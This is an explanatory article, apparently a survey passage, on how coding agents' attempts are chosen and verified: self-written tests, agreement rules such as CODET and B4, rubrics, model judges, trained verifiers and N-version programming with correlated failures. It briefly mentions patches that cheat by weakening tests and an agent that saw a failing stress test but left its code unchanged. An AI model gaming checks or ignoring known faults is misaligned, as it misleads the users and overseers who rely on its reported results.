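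The original tests caught a larger share of the weaker models' wrong programs. Iyengar found that they accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, whose mistakes were presumably subtler. But weak models write so many more wrong programs that their passes can still be less reliable, as Qwen3.5-9B's were compared with GPT-5.5's on Terminal-Bench.

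A small model that uses good tests to choose among several attempts can match or beat a larger model's single attempt. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared eight attempts by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. They used tests from the benchmark to choose among the eight and graded the choice on other tests. The smaller model scored 62.7% on BigCodeBench, against 56.6% for the larger one. It also did better on two other benchmarks and was 0.1 points behind on the fourth.

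Much of the larger model's advantage was that it solved the same tasks more reliably. On BigCodeBench, the two models' pass@50 scores were nearly equal, at 76.9% and 75.5%. But on LiveCodeBench, the smaller model scored 37.1% and the larger 42.9%, so no method of choosing among attempts could make up the whole difference.

### Where the missing successes go

Galanti and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model write the tests itself, along with 500 candidate programs for each task. They chose one candidate per task with the *CODET* method, which looks for large groups of candidates that pass the same tests, and then divided the failures by cause.

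The division depends on each candidate's pattern of passes and failures on the generated tests. If a correct and a wrong candidate have the same pattern, no rule that uses only these results can tell them apart. In the car-park example, programs for both readings of "each started hour" have the same pattern on tests of 30, 120 and 180 minutes. Galanti and colleagues calculated how well an ideal selector would do if it always chose the best pattern and then picked at random among the candidates that shared it. Failures that this selector would avoid count as poor use of the test results. If the pool contains a correct program but the ideal selector would also fail, the failure counts as a weakness of the tests. In the remaining tasks, none of the 500 candidates is correct.

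| Benchmark | Correct program chosen | Lost through poor use of test results | Lost because tests can't separate candidates | No correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

The column for poor use of test results probably overstates what a better rule could gain. The ideal selector is given the pattern of test results that belongs to the correct programs, while a real rule has to infer it from tests whose expected answers may be wrong.

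On BigCodeBench, the model's own tests were a much bigger problem than the rule for choosing a program. In a related experiment with 50 candidates per task, choosing with the model's tests closed 29% of the gap between a random pick and pass@50, while choosing with some of the benchmark's tests closed 69%.

Tests written by a larger model were not much more useful. When Galanti and colleagues kept the same candidate programs but had the 32-billion-parameter model write the tests, selection accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. As in *TestSuiteBench*, using another model did little to cover the missing cases.

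No selector can help with the 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks that have no correct candidate. A task can also end up without a correct candidate for reasons that have little to do with programming. In a separate LiveCodeBench experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, only about a quarter of the answers contained the code block that the grading software expected. For 93 of 175 tasks, none of the 50 attempts contained one.

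Other tasks remain unsolved across many different systems. Iyengar counted 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted agents had solved. Some may be impossible to pass fairly, since OpenAI's audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about a sixth of the benchmark's issues.

In Galanti's study, the model wrote each candidate in a single response, without running any code. Agents that revise their code and tests as they work may lose fewer successes in each of these ways, but the study did not test that.

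### A false statement in the task

An agent's candidates and tests can also both be wrong because they rely on the same mistake about the task. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced such mistakes by adding a false sentence to short programming problems and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, they wrote that the input would already be sorted, and for LiveCodeBench, that inputs would be small. As a control, they also added a true sentence that was irrelevant to the solution.

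The study covered five models, including GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. For each problem, a model wrote 64 candidate programs and a set of tests from the same description. He and colleagues then selected the candidate that passed the most tests. They call it a trap when the pool contains a correct program but the selected one is wrong, so the rate of traps is the selection gap.

| Model and benchmark | Description | Pass@1 | Selected | Pass@64 | Selection gap |
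|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, HumanEval+ | Original | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 4.7 |
| | With false sentence | 69.4% | 72.0% | 84.0% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 7B, MBPP | Original | 65.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% | 11.0 |
| | With false sentence | 57.4% | 64.7% | 84.0% | 19.3 |

In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, selection accuracy fell, by 8.4 points on average, and the selection gap grew, by 4.3 points on average. About half of the loss therefore came from failing to choose a correct program that was in the pool, and the rest came from pools that no longer contained one.

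In one HumanEval problem, a program must decide whether swapping numbers between two lists can make the first list all even. The selector chose a program that found the first even number in the second list and treated every number after it as even. This can fail on a sorted list too, such as 2, 3. None of the generated tests used a list that would expose the error, and the selector passed over a correct program that checked every number.

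The false sentence made such tests rarer. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote tests for HumanEval+ from the original description, 41% of those with list inputs used an unsorted list. Adding the false sentence reduced this to 22%, while adding the irrelevant sentence made almost no difference. He and colleagues then removed the false sentence from the test writer's instructions but kept a set of candidates that had been written with it. The selection gap shrank by 3 to 8 points, depending on which model wrote the tests.

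More tests from the same source did not help much. For the 7-billion-parameter model with the false sentence, going from 5 tests to 30 left the selection gap unchanged on HumanEval+ and reduced it by 2.6 points on MBPP. Evidence from a different source worked better. On the tasks where a wrong choice seemed most likely, the researchers added candidates that the model had written from the original description, after a warning not to rely on convenient assumptions. A language model then checked each candidate for assumptions that the task did not justify. This raised selection accuracy on HumanEval+ from 77.0% to 81.8%, and combining several such reviews raised it to 82.4%.

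In practice, nobody could supply the original description without first knowing which sentence was false. He and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving the false sentence in the reviewer's instructions, and most of the improvement remained. But the new candidates still came from the correct description, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if they came from the wrong one too.

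It is also debatable whether these programs were wrong. If a user promises sorted input, a program that relies on the promise does what the user asked for. The study models a mistaken request better than it models an agent misreading a correct one, and it does not estimate how often real requests contain such mistakes. But both kinds of mistake affect the choice among attempts in a similar way. The tests favour programs that share the mistake, so a correct program can be rejected even when the model has written one.

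## Which ways of choosing among attempts work best?

Methods for choosing among attempts differ in the evidence they use and in which model chooses. Some methods only compare the attempts with one another or run them on tests written by the model that wrote them. Others have a model read each attempt or run new checks on it. An agent verifies its own work only if the model that wrote the attempts also chooses among them. If a different or specially trained model chooses better than chance, the attempts must differ in ways that a judge can detect, but the model that wrote them might not have detected those differences.

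### Counting tests and counting agreement

The simplest rule is to pick the candidate that passes the most generated tests, as He and colleagues did in their experiments with false task descriptions. This works well only when most of the tests are right.

Another method doesn't need expected outputs. It runs all the candidates on the same inputs, groups those that give identical outputs, and picks a program from the largest group. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, chose programs this way. The idea is that correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

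The *CODET* method of Chen and colleagues combines the two rules. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It can then submit any program from the group with the highest score. The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. It is a form of self-verification because one model writes both the programs and the tests.

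With the Codex model code-davinci-002 and 100 programs for each HumanEval problem, a random pick was right 47.0% of the time, a pick from the largest group 55.1% and *CODET*'s pick 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs was right for 92.1% of the problems (pass@100). Picking from the largest group therefore closed 18% of the gap between a random pick and pass@100, and *CODET* closed 42%. On APPS, *CODET* closed 23% of the gap on introductory problems, 17% on interview problems and 4% on the harder competition problems. Correct programs are rare on hard problems, so they seldom form a large group.

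Wrong programs also agree with each other more often than the method assumes. For CodeGen, an open model, choosing from the largest group of agreeing programs gave a correct answer 27.3% of the time on HumanEval, slightly less than the 29.7% from choosing at random.

### How a shared mistake wins

In the car-park example, the first hour is free and each started hour after that costs 2 euros. Suppose a model writes five programs. Three correctly round a partial hour up, and two round it down. The model also writes five tests, the last two of which come from the same misreading as the wrong programs:

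| Test | Three programs that round up (correct) | Two programs that round down (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes cost 0 euros | Pass | Pass |
| 120 minutes cost 2 euros | Pass | Pass |
| 150 minutes cost 4 euros | Pass | Fail |
| 150 minutes cost 2 euros | Fail | Pass |
| 210 minutes cost 4 euros | Fail | Pass |

Choosing the program that passes the most tests gives a wrong program, because the wrong programs pass four tests and the correct ones pass three. Choosing from the largest group gives a correct program. *CODET* multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass. It also selects a correct program, but the scores are close, at 3 × 3 = 9 for the correct group and 2 × 4 = 8 for the wrong one.

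Now suppose that only two of the five programs round up and three round down. The wrong group is larger and passes more tests, so all three rules choose a wrong program. *CODET* scores the wrong group 12 and the correct group 6. Writing more programs and tests would not help if the model kept misreading the request at the same rate.

### The most probable explanation

Multiplying two counts is only a rule of thumb. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) works out the best possible choice from the table of passes and failures alone. It picks the most probable way of labelling all the programs and tests as right or wrong. The method assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, while a wrong program passes correct tests at one unknown rate and wrong tests at another. The shares of programs and tests that are correct are also unknown.

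B4 averages over the possible values of these four rates. If all values are equally likely beforehand, a rate for which *n* of *m* cases came out positive contributes the factor

1 / ((*m* + 1) × C(*m*, *n*)),

where C(*m*, *n*) is again the number of ways to pick *n* items out of *m*. The product of the four factors shows how well a labelling explains the table. For the version with three wrong programs, the two main labellings compare as follows:

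| | If rounding up is right | If rounding down is right |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by wrong programs on correct tests | 6 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Passes by wrong programs on wrong tests | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct programs | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct tests | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Product of the four factors | 1/21,168,000 | 1/3,402,000 |

The calculation favours the wrong programs by about 6 to 1. In the version with three correct programs, it favours the correct ones by about 46 to 1, a much wider margin than *CODET*'s 9 to 8.

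The full B4 method uses more informed assumptions about the rates. In tests with five models and three benchmarks, it beat the best earlier rule by up to 12% on average in relative terms, and by up to 50% where correct programs were rare. But the calculation assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples, and that each pass or failure depends only on whether that program and that test are correct. Both assumptions fail when the model misreads the task in the same way in its programs and its tests. The programs that round down pass the last two tests because the model made the same mistake in both. B4 treats such a match between wrong programs and wrong tests as an unlikely coincidence, so it counts these passes as evidence that the programs are right.

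### Soft and hard scores

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) puts most of these rules into one framework and compares a hard and a soft version of each. Under hard scoring, two programs agree only if they get the same result on every test. Soft scoring uses the share of tests on which their results match. When programs are scored by the tests they pass, the hard version counts only the test suites that a program passes completely, and the soft version averages the share of tests passed.

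Soft scores are much less noisy than hard ones. Suppose two programs would agree on 80% of all possible tests, and we compare them on ten random ones. They agree on all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the hard score is 1 that often and 0 otherwise, while the soft score is usually close to 0.8. Menet and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the square of a score's average divided by its variance, which here is 0.12 for the hard score and 40 for the soft one. They prove that with *m* test suites the soft ratio is always at least *m*² times the hard one.

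In their experiments, three open models each wrote ten programs and ten test suites per problem. On a set of quantum-programming problems, a random program from GPT-OSS-120B was right 42.0% of the time. Soft scoring raised the accuracy of choosing by test count from 48.5% to 54.1%, and that of *CODET* from 51.3% to 54.1%. Choosing by agreement among programs, without counting the tests they passed, was right about 47% of the time with either kind of score. Soft test counting also did better than B4. On BigCodeBench-Hard, however, *CODET* with soft scoring was right 38.2% of the time for the same model, barely better than the 37.2% for a random pick.

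Reducing noise does not remove shared errors. In the car-park version with three correct programs, soft scoring makes *CODET* choose a wrong one. Programs that round up and programs that round down get the same result on two of the five tests, so each counts as 40% similar to the other. This changes the group scores from 3 and 2 to 3.8 and 3.2, which narrows the correct group's lead. Multiplying by the number of tests passed gives 11.4 for the correct programs and 12.8 for the wrong ones. Menet and colleagues also found that hard scores ranked programs by true correctness slightly more accurately than soft scores did, so a better signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee a better choice.

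The same paper examines agents that revise their programs after seeing test results. It proves that running code can remove uncertainty about things like how a library behaves, but cannot settle what an ambiguous request means. To estimate the size of this limit, Menet and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B ten rounds of feedback, either from the hidden tests or from tests it wrote itself. Its final score was higher with the hidden tests by 31 percentage points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 16 points on the quantum problems. The scores were almost the same on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions include example inputs and outputs.

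These differences also reflect how well the model writes tests. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved a lot with feedback from the hidden tests but hardly at all with feedback from tests they wrote themselves, although they were given the same descriptions as Qwen3-235B.

### Checklists for patches

These methods are harder to use on large software projects, because running tests takes a lot of setup and two good patches may look different. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent writes a checklist, or rubric, and a language model uses it to grade each patch without running the code.

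The rubric-writing agent first explores the project to find the relevant code and conventions. It then writes roughly 13 to 26 criteria under four headings: whether the patch changes the right files and no more, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening tests), and whether it should run properly. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* from 1 for "nice to have" to 3 for "must have". The judge gives it a mark *sᵢ* of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not, and the patch's score is

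*S* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

Two Qwen models each made 16 attempts at the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the rubrics with four other ways of choosing a patch:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B: solved | Gap closed | Qwen3-Coder-30B: solved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Text most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
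| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Judge reads the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 62% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

Rubrics did best for both Qwen models, but the Qwen models weren't checking their own patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, the tests and the comparison patches, and GPT-5 did the judging. Both are much stronger than the Qwen models, so someone with access to Claude or GPT-5 would probably do better to have it fix the issue. Picking the patch whose text is most similar to the others, the only method in the table that uses no outside model, did almost as well as Claude's tests.

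The rubrics may sometimes have been right to mark down patches that passed the hidden tests. GPT-5 reviewed criteria that had lowered these patches' scores and judged 54% of the criteria useful, often because they pointed to a missed root cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% were mostly redundant or too specific about how to fix the issue.

### Comparing two attempts at a time

When a language model scores attempts on a scale of 1 to 5, many get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks these ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. Both would normally get a 5, but their weighted averages are 4.70 and 4.55.

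In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. In the correct attempt, it compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the incorrect one, it tested only on a database it had made itself. An ordinary judge compared the two attempts 100 times. It preferred the correct one 12 times and tied them 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have picked the correct one about 56 times. Using expected scores picked it 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

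The full method scores each attempt on three questions: whether it meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the log shows signs of errors. It repeats each comparison eight times and averages the results. To reduce the number of comparisons, it first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any bias the judge has towards one position. It then compares the leaders with all the other attempts.

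On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three of the 89 tasks. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain.

On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The attempts averaged 76.1%, and the chosen ones scored 78.2%, which closed 25% of the gap between the average and the 84.4% that perfect choices would have scored. But always submitting Opus 4.5's attempt would have scored 76.8%, so the judge added only 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500. In both experiments, the judge was a different model from those that wrote the attempts.

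### Small models trained to choose

A model can also be trained to choose among attempts. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 agent sessions in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. Scout was trained first on explanations of these labels written by Gemini 3 Flash, then by labelling sessions itself.

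Most steps in a session are correct, so a verifier could score well just by approving everything. The reward for a failed session is therefore the share of correct steps that Scout recognizes times the share of mistakes it catches, which is zero if Scout approves every step. Scout ranks finished attempts by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when judging whether each is correct.

| Chooser | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
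|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

All three chose from the same attempts, which came from the LLM-as-a-Verifier project. Rahman and colleagues report that a single attempt succeeded 81.8% of the time on Terminal-Bench and 75.6% on SWE-bench, so choosing with Gemini 3 Flash was slightly worse than making a single attempt on Terminal-Bench. Scout's much larger gain there may partly reflect familiarity, since most of its training sessions came from Terminal-Bench tasks. On BixBench, a set of biology tasks unlike anything in its training, choosing with Scout raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

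*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the results of a project's tests without running them. Using these predictions to choose among eight attempts raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier trained verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. However, the SWE-World model receives the hidden tests and the reference patch as input, so it can only remove the need to run tests that already exist.

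### Choosing among one's own attempts

In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the same model writes ten attempts and chooses among them. One copy of the model looks for places where the attempts differ and checks them against the task's files. A second copy looks for errors that all the attempts share, including requirements that none of them addresses. A third copy reads both sets of findings and picks the attempt with the fewest serious defects.

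Agreement is worth challenging because all of a model's attempts can agree on a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, ten times, and 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

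WorkBuddy Bench, which mixes coding, office and web tasks, is closer to software work. The shares below refer to points on the benchmark's own scale.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gap closed | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 73.2 | 0% | 79.0 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 74.0 | 6% | 79.3 | 3% |
| Agent with the same tools but no set procedure | 75.1 | 13% | 80.9 | 18% |
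| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 75.3 | 14% | 81.7 | 26% |
| VeriHarness | 77.8 | 32% | 83.0 | 38% |
| Perfect choice | 87.7 | 100% | 89.4 | 100% |

Access to the files and tools accounts for less than half of the improvement. The rest comes from VeriHarness's procedure and its library of common errors to look for, which people wrote, so the self-verification here includes some human knowledge of how this kind of work goes wrong.

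Errors shared by all the attempts remained hard to find. On the APEX-Agents tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing with Opus 4.8 gained only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 where they disagreed. When all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, choosing among them can't correct it, and the model often failed to detect the error too. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step.

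### Turning a task into required checks

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* relies on the record of what an agent did. The system in Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, reconstructs the environment that the agent left behind and runs new checks there:

1. A model reads the task and a description of the starting environment, and lists the conditions that a result must meet. It does not see the agent's work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like passing the tests it was given.
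2. A critic looks for a result that would meet every condition and still fail the task, which would be a false pass. It also looks for a good result that would break one of the conditions, which would be a false alarm. The list goes through up to four rounds of criticism.
3. For each condition, one copy of the model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check really settles the question.
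4. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts as a pass, and the agent's own record is not enough to verify a result.

One Terminal-Bench task required a fast function to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector that together satisfied a given equation. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries as large as 10²³, for which an agent's function returned a result that did not satisfy the equation. The function had passed the official tests because they checked only one matrix of each size. The agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure, but the agent did not change the code.

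Sun and colleagues tested the system on five attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so the choice mattered only for the other 36. Agent-as-a-Verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, received credit for 30 of them. LLM-as-a-Verifier received credit for 24 when Luna scored the transcripts and about 28 when DeepSeek judged its own attempts.

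The scoring rule favours Agent-as-a-Verifier, which gets credit if any of its top-ranked attempts passes. It has only five possible verdicts, so attempts can easily tie. If a right and a wrong attempt tie for first place, the system gets full credit, but a user would have to pick one and would be wrong half the time. Ties are much rarer with LLM-as-a-Verifier's finer scores. LLM-as-a-Verifier was also at a disadvantage with Luna, which does not provide the probabilities of its scores. DeepSeek does provide them, and Agent-as-a-Verifier leads DeepSeek's judgement of its own work by only about two tasks, which ties alone could explain.

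In two of the six tasks that Agent-as-a-Verifier missed, it accepted a wrong attempt because it assumed that something the agent had produced was correct. For example, it judged a repaired database by comparing it with the agent's own repair. In two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read the task too literally. One task named three Python libraries, and the verifier rejected a program for also importing `sys`, which comes with Python. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive checks. Replacing Luna with a stronger model fixed some mistakes, but not the database comparison or the literal reading of the library list.

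The checks also take tens of minutes per attempt, while the agent took about three minutes to produce one. Someone could use that time to generate many more attempts, but having more would not make choosing among them any easier.

The system can also check an agent's work while the agent is still running. When GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and verifier, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the verifier. It solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not test how well the agent would do alone with the same extra time.

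### Comparing the methods

The share of the gap closed puts results from different benchmarks on a common scale:

| Study and task | Attempts | Who chooses | Random → chosen → perfect | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (*CODET*): HumanEval | 100 | Author model | 47.0 → 65.8 → 92.1 | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues (*CODET*): APPS competition problems | 50 | Author model | 1.8 → 2.2 → 12.1 | 4% |
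| Zhang and colleagues: WorkBuddy, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | Author model | 79.0 → 83.0 → 89.4 | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues: WorkBuddy, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | Author model | 73.2 → 77.8 → 87.7 | 32% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B | 16 | Stronger models | 22.6 → 40.6 → 51.4 | 62% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | Stronger models | 39.6 → 54.2 → 65.6 | 56% |
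| Kwok and colleagues: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | Another model | 83.1 → 86.5 → 92.1 | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified | 3 | Another model | 76.1 → 78.2 → 84.4 | 25% |

The table does not rank the methods fairly, because the share of the gap that a method closes also depends on the attempts it chooses from. The score for perfect choice rises as attempts are added, so a method can close a smaller share just because it had more attempts. The task was also easiest for Rubrics in one respect, since strong models were judging the work of much weaker ones. The table omits Scout and Agent-as-a-Verifier because their shares can't be calculated without the scores for random and perfect choice on their exact sets of attempts.

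Comparisons are more reliable when the methods choose among the same attempts, and in those comparisons the methods that searched the project's files for evidence usually did better. Rubrics based on a study of the project beat a judge given only the issue and the patch, and VeriHarness beat LLM-as-a-Verifier with both models. But access to the project was not enough by itself. Claude's tests for the Qwen patches did worse than the judge without access to the project, and an agent with VeriHarness's tools but not its procedure did no better than LLM-as-a-Verifier.

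## Can second programs, stated properties or proofs replace known answers?

The more successful ways of choosing among attempts used evidence from outside the attempts, but a language model usually still had to decide what the right output was. Software testers have older ways to check a program when nobody knows the right answers. They can compare it with a second program, test its output for properties that every right answer must have, or prove that the program meets a formal specification. These methods used to take a lot of skilled work, but coding agents have made them much easier to attempt.

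### Comparing two programs

For programs without an oracle, Weyuker suggested a pseudo-oracle, a second program that somebody else writes from the same specification. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates every difference. Testers now call this differential testing. If the specification allows only one right answer, a difference proves that at least one program is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the answer.

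Agreement proves much less, because both programs may have made the same mistake. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put this into a formula. Let *E* be the chance that a program written by a certain model gives a wrong output on a random input, and *I* the chance that two of its programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most *E* + *E*. So

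*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the model's programs must be wrong at least 15% of the time. If they never disagree, the formula gives a minimum error rate of zero, which holds whether every program is right or every program is wrong in the same way.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, usually comparing ten programs per problem. Disagreement between the programs revealed about two thirds of the problems on which a model made errors. There were no false alarms, but an alarm shows only that the model sometimes gets the problem wrong, not which program to discard. On the remaining third, the programs agreed on every input tried even though at least some of them were wrong. Comparing 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only 8 percentage points.

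*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes each program sampled from a model as an independent attempt at the task. Agreement between programs is stronger evidence that they are correct if the attempts are independent. Researchers first tested that assumption on programs written by people.

### Independent programmers who failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the finished system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and failed independently, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

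Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile-defence system from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program receives simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted.

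Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working independently got them wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

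A second program can still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that a majority vote of three programs would fail 37 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, though the vote would have failed only about once in a million if the programs had failed independently.

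The improvement is also hard to predict. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the four worst programs from the data, the improvement shrank from 19-fold to 7-fold, but when they removed the 15 worst, it grew to 92-fold. In another experiment with 20 programs, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on which simulated sensors had failed. Nobody can know how much a second or third version adds without measuring how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that almost never fails, no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently.

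### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, using harnesses that included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
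|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million tests | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures for a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting helped them less. It cut their average number of failures to a third, mostly by outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times.

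Most of the remaining failures came from one mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the maximum radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program would reject them.

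The published counts almost exactly match what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program would then have the fault 37.5% of the time, and a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have it 31% of the time. Changing the language or the harness did not remove the fault, because programs in all three languages and from several agents failed on identical sets of inputs. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. Their data support that for rare faults, but voting did little to reduce the common one.

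A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result. It tested twelve mostly small or older models on 224 contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and simulated majority votes among the rest. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. This fell to 24% when all five came from one model.

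Asking the models to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference to which tests they failed. Using different models reduced the overlap in failures more, and some pairs of models had much less overlap than others. Failures overlapped most on boundary cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a tester would most want a second program to compare against.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

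Evidence from outside programming suggests that better models share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

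Shared mistakes also affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues used each company's best model as an answer key and found that it overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when they differed from its own.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

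Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how often two models would make the same mistake in code, because two models can easily pick the same wrong option out of three, while two wrong programs can differ in many ways. A second program can also expose a fault in the first despite having faults of its own, because the two can fail on different inputs. But strong models from different companies can still write programs with identical failures, as the agents that confused the two circles did.

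### Relations between runs

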